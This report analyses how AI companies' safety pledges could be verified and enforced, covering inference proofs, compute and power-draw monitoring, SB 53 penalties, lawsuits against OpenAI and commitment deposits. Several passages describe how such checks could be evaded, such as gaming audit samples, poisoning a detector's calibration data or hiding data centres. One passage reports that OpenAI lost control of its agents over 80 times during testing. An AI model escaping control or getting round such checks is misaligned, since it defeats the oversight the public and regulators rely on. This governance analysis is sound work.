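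Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covers. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are public. FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with academic researchers, does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, notes that a reply a company had cut short would still pass FlashProve's check.

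Sable and FlashProve also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. Unless a company sold the whole-number version, its proofs would be about a slightly different model from the one its customers use.

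Song's alternative leaves the company's normal model in place and checks a random sample of its calculations. The company derives the sample from a hash of its own records, so it could secretly retry until it got a convenient one. Song allows for this by requiring 315 samples per reply, but under the default settings a company could still do almost half of the work wrongly without being caught. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the computing power.

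Auditors with access to the weights can run the model again, which takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *TOPLOC* describes a way to store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests, an auditor who repeated the calculation could detect every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for convincing people whom the company would not trust with its model.

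### Checking computing power

An offer to slow down if rivals also slow down depends on knowing whether those rivals are still training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways to show that chips are not being used for a large training run. The owner can arrange the chips so that they can't do such a run, for example in small groups, with connections between them too slow for the groups to train a model together. Or the owner can account for what the chips did, hour by hour.

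The more chips an owner has, the larger the share of their hours it must account for. Suppose Tarn promises not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, and each of its chips can perform 400 trillion useful operations a second. With 10,000 chips, Tarn could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors accounted for 90 per cent of the chip-hours, the other 10 per cent would allow a training run only about an eighth as large as the limit. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained 10 per cent would be enough to exceed the limit.

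Inspectors also need to know whether the accounts are true. They could repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that they also hash and timestamp all the traffic entering and leaving the company's data centre. The company would later have to show that its declared work matched that traffic.

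Electricity use provides evidence that does not depend on the company's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detector trained only on recordings of permitted work caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with ordinary use of a model. It typically took three seconds to detect each one, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

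The detector must learn from a sample that contains only permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all the training in one hidden run and raised no false alarms that might have exposed the fault. An inspector would therefore need to be sure what the chip was doing during the original recording. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million parameters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extended the idea to whole data centres but tested it on synthetic measurements, because it had no access to real ones.

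None of this would reveal a data centre that Tarn had kept secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, since a large secret cluster would leave many chips unaccounted for. Governments would have to do the tracking, because a company cannot trace its rivals' purchases.

### Checking training data

Suppose Tarn promises not to train its models on research papers about dangerous viruses. It could hash every document in its training data, publish a single fingerprint of the whole list and let the Ashby Institute inspect documents chosen at random. This would show that Tarn had not altered the list since, but not that it had trained only on those documents.

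To close that gap, Tarn would have to prove every step of the training, which is still far off. In Liang and colleagues' survey of earlier systems, Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take about 2.8 years, for a model some 40,000 times smaller than the one FlashProve handles.

The institute could instead look for traces of the papers in the finished model. With a system like zkLLMPoT, Tarn could prove how well the model predicts the text of a particular paper. If the model predicted the text unusually well, it would probably have memorised the paper, which would suggest a breach. An ordinary result would be weaker evidence that Tarn had kept its word, because a model can learn from a paper without memorising it.

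### Promises that no proof can reach

A company can more easily prove that it did something than that it did not. One signed record can show that Tarn tested a model, but to show that it never trained a forbidden one, Tarn would need evidence about every computer it could have used.

Proofs also depend on honest inputs. If the tax office signed Varga's records digitally, she could prove that none of her declared income came from an AI company without a safety framework, and she would not have to show her salary even to her accountant. If she had typed the records herself, the same proof would be worthless, even if the mathematics were sound.

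Many pledges, such as "We will put safety first", do not correspond to any file or calculation. A proof also could not establish why Tarn chose a limit of 20 per cent, or whether it intends to keep to that limit next year.

Tarn could still make part of the pledge checkable by promising that its servers will load only models with a passing score in the public log. Secure hardware could then stop Tarn from selling an untested model by mistake or because a manager was rushing. Tarn could avoid this restriction by moving to ordinary servers, but its models' answers would no longer carry the signed records, and any customer whose software checked for them would notice.

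## Penalties and legal force

Nobody can fine a signatory for ignoring the White House commitments of 2023 or the September 2026 accord. But a voluntary statement can gain legal force if a law requires the company to follow it, if it misleads customers or investors, or if the company writes it into a contract. People can also set their own penalty by handing over money that they lose if they break their word.

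### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if:

chance of paying the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the promise

The largest fine under California's Senate Bill 53 is $1 million per violation. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised, with a 50% chance that the state would detect this and fine it $1 million. The expected fine would be $500,000, a hundredth of the gain. Even if the company were certain to pay the fine, it would end up $49 million ahead. With a 50% chance of paying, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the company.

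Tarn's chance of paying may be lower than one in two, because the state has to notice the breach, decide to sue and then win. If the chances of these steps are 50, 50 and 80 per cent, Tarn has only a 20 per cent chance of paying, and the fine would have to exceed $250 million to deter a breach.

Other losses could make up the difference. If the state had the original one in two chance of catching Tarn, and these losses followed only when it did, they would have to exceed $99 million. For example, Tarn might lose $60 million in profit from departing customers, spend $15 million replacing staff who resigned in protest, and pay $30 million to settle lawsuits. The total of $105 million would be just enough. If the customers stayed because Tarn's rivals were no more careful, Tarn would profit from breaking the promise.

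The assumed gain of $50 million is plausible for a large developer. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", as Fortune (2026) reported. It did not give a figure, but a company with billions of dollars in annual sales could easily earn $50 million by releasing a leading model a few weeks early.

The formula leaves out managers who obey the law because it is the law. It also treats every penalty as a fine, and a fine lets a company keep what it gained. A court order that stops a release could remove the gain.

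### What California's law enforces

Senate Bill 53 lets large frontier developers design their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A voluntary promise to run a certain test therefore becomes a legal duty once the company puts it in its framework.

According to the text of the act, which the legislation database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state can fine a large developer for four kinds of failure:

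- not publishing or sending a required document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its framework;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not complying with its own framework.

A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, so a customer or watchdog that finds a breach can complain but cannot sue the company under this act. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

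Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The higher maximum would have raised Tarn's expected fine to $5 million, still only a tenth of its gain.

The law's supporters can answer that deterrence was not its main purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check their claims. A small fine may be enough to make a company publish a document that costs little to write, but it is much less likely to make the company follow that document when doing so would delay an important release.

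### The allegation against OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul commitments, first accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. It argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI said the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but accepted that the wording was ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported the group's reply that OpenAI should then have clarified the wording before the release.

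The group's second allegation, in September, concerned the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal duties. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

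OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices met particular regulations.

That reply works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks under the older framework, and the new framework describes its top cyber tier in very similar terms, so readers could work out Astra's tier. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework does not assess loss of control, so readers could not work out a tier for that risk. This was a serious gap so soon after the Hugging Face attack in July.

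The wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company a stronger defence than its public reply did. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, and also its loss-of-control tiers, except those for risks from AI that improves itself. But the framework also states, without any such qualification, that OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk.

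Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish, by the time it releases a model, a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it would have difficulty explaining why the summary left them out. If it did not assign them, it would have to argue that doing so was inappropriate or impracticable for three models in a row. The allegation is therefore credible, but a court could find for OpenAI on the wording alone.

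If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately, for four risks and three releases, would raise the maximum to $12 million.

### What the state did next

California Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

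On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit centres on the Hugging Face attack rather than the missing tiers. It relies partly on OpenAI's voluntary assurances, alleging that the company assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight but "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

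The complaint also shows how legal powers can help with detection. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that outsiders could not have worked out from its published reports. But the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents.

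California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, seeking money and a court order to end the risky testing. Such an order could matter more to OpenAI than any fine because it could delay the company's next models. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also promised that the company would keep working with the state.

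### Why a company may promise less

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that under Senate Bill 53 "it's totally up to [companies] to choose what the rules are." A company that must follow the rules it chooses has a reason to choose easy ones.

Suppose Tarn runs ten safety tests before each release and has a 2 per cent chance of accidentally skipping each one. If it promises all ten in its framework, it should expect 0.2 violations per release. If it promises only two but still runs all ten, it should expect 0.04. Under the law, Tarn would therefore be treated more harshly for being more open about its testing.

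With a fine of $1 million per violation, and assuming the state caught every violation, Tarn would save only $160,000 per release by promising two tests instead of ten. It might accept the added risk of promising ten to impress its customers. A fine of $100 million would give Tarn a much better reason to run the tests it had promised, but it would also raise the saving from promising fewer to $16 million. So raising the fine without also setting minimum contents could lead companies to write frameworks that require very little and follow them faithfully.

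OpenAI's two frameworks are consistent with this incentive. The newer one, OpenAI's designated framework under the California law, is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements". Practices that go further belong to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can argue it has no legal duty to follow. OpenAI also had an innocent reason to separate them, since they define catastrophic risk differently and cover different models. OpenAI still faces some legal risk, because the ban on misleading statements applies to what it says about managing catastrophic risk under either document.

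Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying more of what a framework must contain. Ziosi lists the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which opposed the original bill, has asked for a stronger law. The attack may have convinced OpenAI that the rules were too weak. OpenAI may also have noticed that stricter rules would cost it little extra if it was already paying for new safeguards, while its rivals would have to start paying for them.

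### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, but they must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature originally approved. These fines are small, but the act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which could improve the chance that violations would be detected.

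The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, still has to meet the act's requirements in some other way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under the code.

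The code also sets a minimum for what a signatory must promise about safety. It names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, and the same four appear in OpenAI's new framework. It also asks signatories to define tiers of risk. OpenAI wrote the framework to satisfy both the code and the California law, which is probably why it contains tiers that the California law alone would not have required. A promise made to satisfy a European code may therefore have become enforceable in California.

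### Deceptive claims to customers and investors

Consumer law can penalise a false promise even if no AI law mentions it. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled without a fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. By October 2026 the FTC was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other AI developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

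States can often seek penalties for a first violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law, among other grounds, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's complaint seeks to make Altman, who made many of the company's public statements, personally liable.

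The table applies these laws to Tarn's decision to skip its tests for a gain of $50 million. It assumes that Tarn has an annual turnover of $20 billion, misled 100,000 customers and has a 50% chance of paying the maximum.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty | Enough to deter Tarn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | No |
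| EU AI Act | $600 million | $300 million | Yes |
| California's unfair competition law | $250 million | $125 million | Yes |
| Florida's deceptive practices law | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

Courts and regulators seldom impose the maximum penalty, and a state suing under the consumer laws would have to prove that Tarn's statement was likely to mislead people. Even so, the general laws on deception could deter Tarn more than the state laws written for AI would.

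These laws can apply to statements about a company's conduct as well as its products. In 2002 California's Supreme Court let a suit proceed over Nike's claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Courts are less receptive to suits over vague claims, which are also harder for graders to fault. "Safety is at the heart of what we do" is difficult to prove false, whereas "we test every model before release" is false if the company skipped one.

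Similar rules protect investors. If a company's registration statement for selling shares contains an important falsehood, American investors can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Safety claims can lead to liability under such rules. After a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million.

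Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball reported. The company promises nothing by giving this warning, and the warning protects it from the complaint that it hid the risk. A statement in the same prospectus that Anthropic follows a particular safety procedure would give investors a commitment they could enforce.

### OpenAI's founding promises

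OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that promised to develop AI to benefit humanity. American charities must use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general can enforce this, so OpenAI's mission had legal force from the start. In September 2025, while OpenAI was trying to restructure its for-profit business, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told its board that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce this, according to MLex (2025).

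The following month they allowed the restructuring on conditions. One condition is that directors of the for-profit company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. This is more specific than the original mission and has named enforcers, but outsiders would still find it hard to tell what the directors had considered.

In 2024 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued over its change of direction. During the trial in spring 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to reopen the agreement because of the evidence emerging in court, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its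 founding promises. The case shows how a gradual breach can escape judgment if the person who relied on the promise waits for clearer evidence until the time limit has passed.

### Suing companies over their own warnings

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's unfair competition law. They want a court order rather than money. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. It cites statements by their leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a warning in Anthropic's amended registration statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to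 cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

Most of the statements it quotes express beliefs about danger rather than promises, and the organisations use them as evidence of what the companies knew. A successful suit on this basis could make dangerous development more expensive, but it could also discourage executives from voicing their worries. People outside the companies would then lose some of the most useful information they have about the risks.

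The plaintiffs must also show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, California has allowed private parties to bring such cases only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct. An organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the problem. Customers or investors who relied on a specific broken promise would have a more direct claim.

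### Deposits forfeited on breach

An individual's pledge rarely falls under any of these laws, and courts in common-law countries generally will not enforce a promise made for nothing in return. The person can instead sign a commitment contract, an agreement to forfeit something if they break the pledge. The safest version is a deposit that a third party already holds, because someone who breaks the pledge may also break a promise to pay.

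Ines Varga, the invented engineer who promised not to work for AI developers without a safety framework, agreed to forfeit three months' pay, or £15,000, if she broke her word. One of these developers might offer her £40,000 more than she earns now for a year's work. If her accountant had a 90 per cent chance of noticing, her expected loss would be £13,500, so the deposit alone would not stop her. It would have to exceed about £44,000, which many engineers could not afford to lock away. A smaller deposit could still help if she was already inclined to refuse.

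If Varga's forfeited money would go to a charity she admires, she could tell herself that breaking the promise had done some good. The website stickK, which Yale economists helped to found, lets users name an organisation they oppose instead. The person who decides whether she failed should not receive the money, because they would then gain from ruling against her.

There is good evidence that deposits can change behaviour, although it comes from people trying to give up smoking. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered some smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a urine test after six months. Only 11 per cent accepted, but the smokers offered the account, including those who declined it, were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who were not offered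 it. A surprise test after a year gave a similar result. If the account affected only those who opened it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

A larger American trial compared deposits with rewards. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015) offered some smokers $800 for quitting and others $650 plus the return of their own $150 deposit:

| Offer | Accepted | Stopped smoking for six months |
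|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 90% | 15.7% |
| Deposit and reward | 13.7% | 10.2% |

The percentages for stopping cover everyone who received each offer, including those who turned it down. The deposit did worse overall because so few people accepted it. The researchers estimated that the deposit worked better among people who would have accepted either offer.

A movement that required a large deposit for an AI pledge should therefore expect far fewer signatures, but each would be stronger evidence of sincerity. The comparison with smoking is limited because smokers want to quit and struggle with a daily temptation, while an engineer may break a pledge after carefully considering a single job offer. A urine test is also easier to interpret than most evidence about someone's work.

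An online community can pool its deposits. Lowmoor, the invented group that releases open-weight models, could place £100,000 with a foundation that would pay it to a safety charity if the Ashby Institute ruled that Lowmoor had published a forbidden model. If 200 members contributed £500 each, every member would have a reason to watch the others. But a member who expected to gain more than £500 from publishing a forbidden model could still do so and lose everyone's deposits, so the group would also need to limit who can upload files.

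Software can sometimes impose a penalty automatically. Participants who help run the Ethereum cryptocurrency network deposit at least 32 units of the currency, and the network destroys part of the deposit if they sign two contradictory records. This works because any computer can detect the contradiction. An AI community could use the same method to enforce a promise never to sign two different versions of a test record, but software could not determine whether a member had "supported" the development of weapons.

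### Licence terms

Licences let a community impose conditions on strangers. In 2008 a US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence may be infringing copyright. The copyright owner can then ask a court to stop them, even if the software was free. Programmers have also won cases in Germany against companies that used free software without following its licence.

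These cases give commercial users a reason to comply, because a court can stop them from selling a product. The same threat is less certain to work for AI models, because it is legally unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool for military intelligence on Meta's Llama model, whose licence prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back. Little is known about how often users obey such terms, so a licence that forbids dangerous uses is weak evidence that those uses will not happen.
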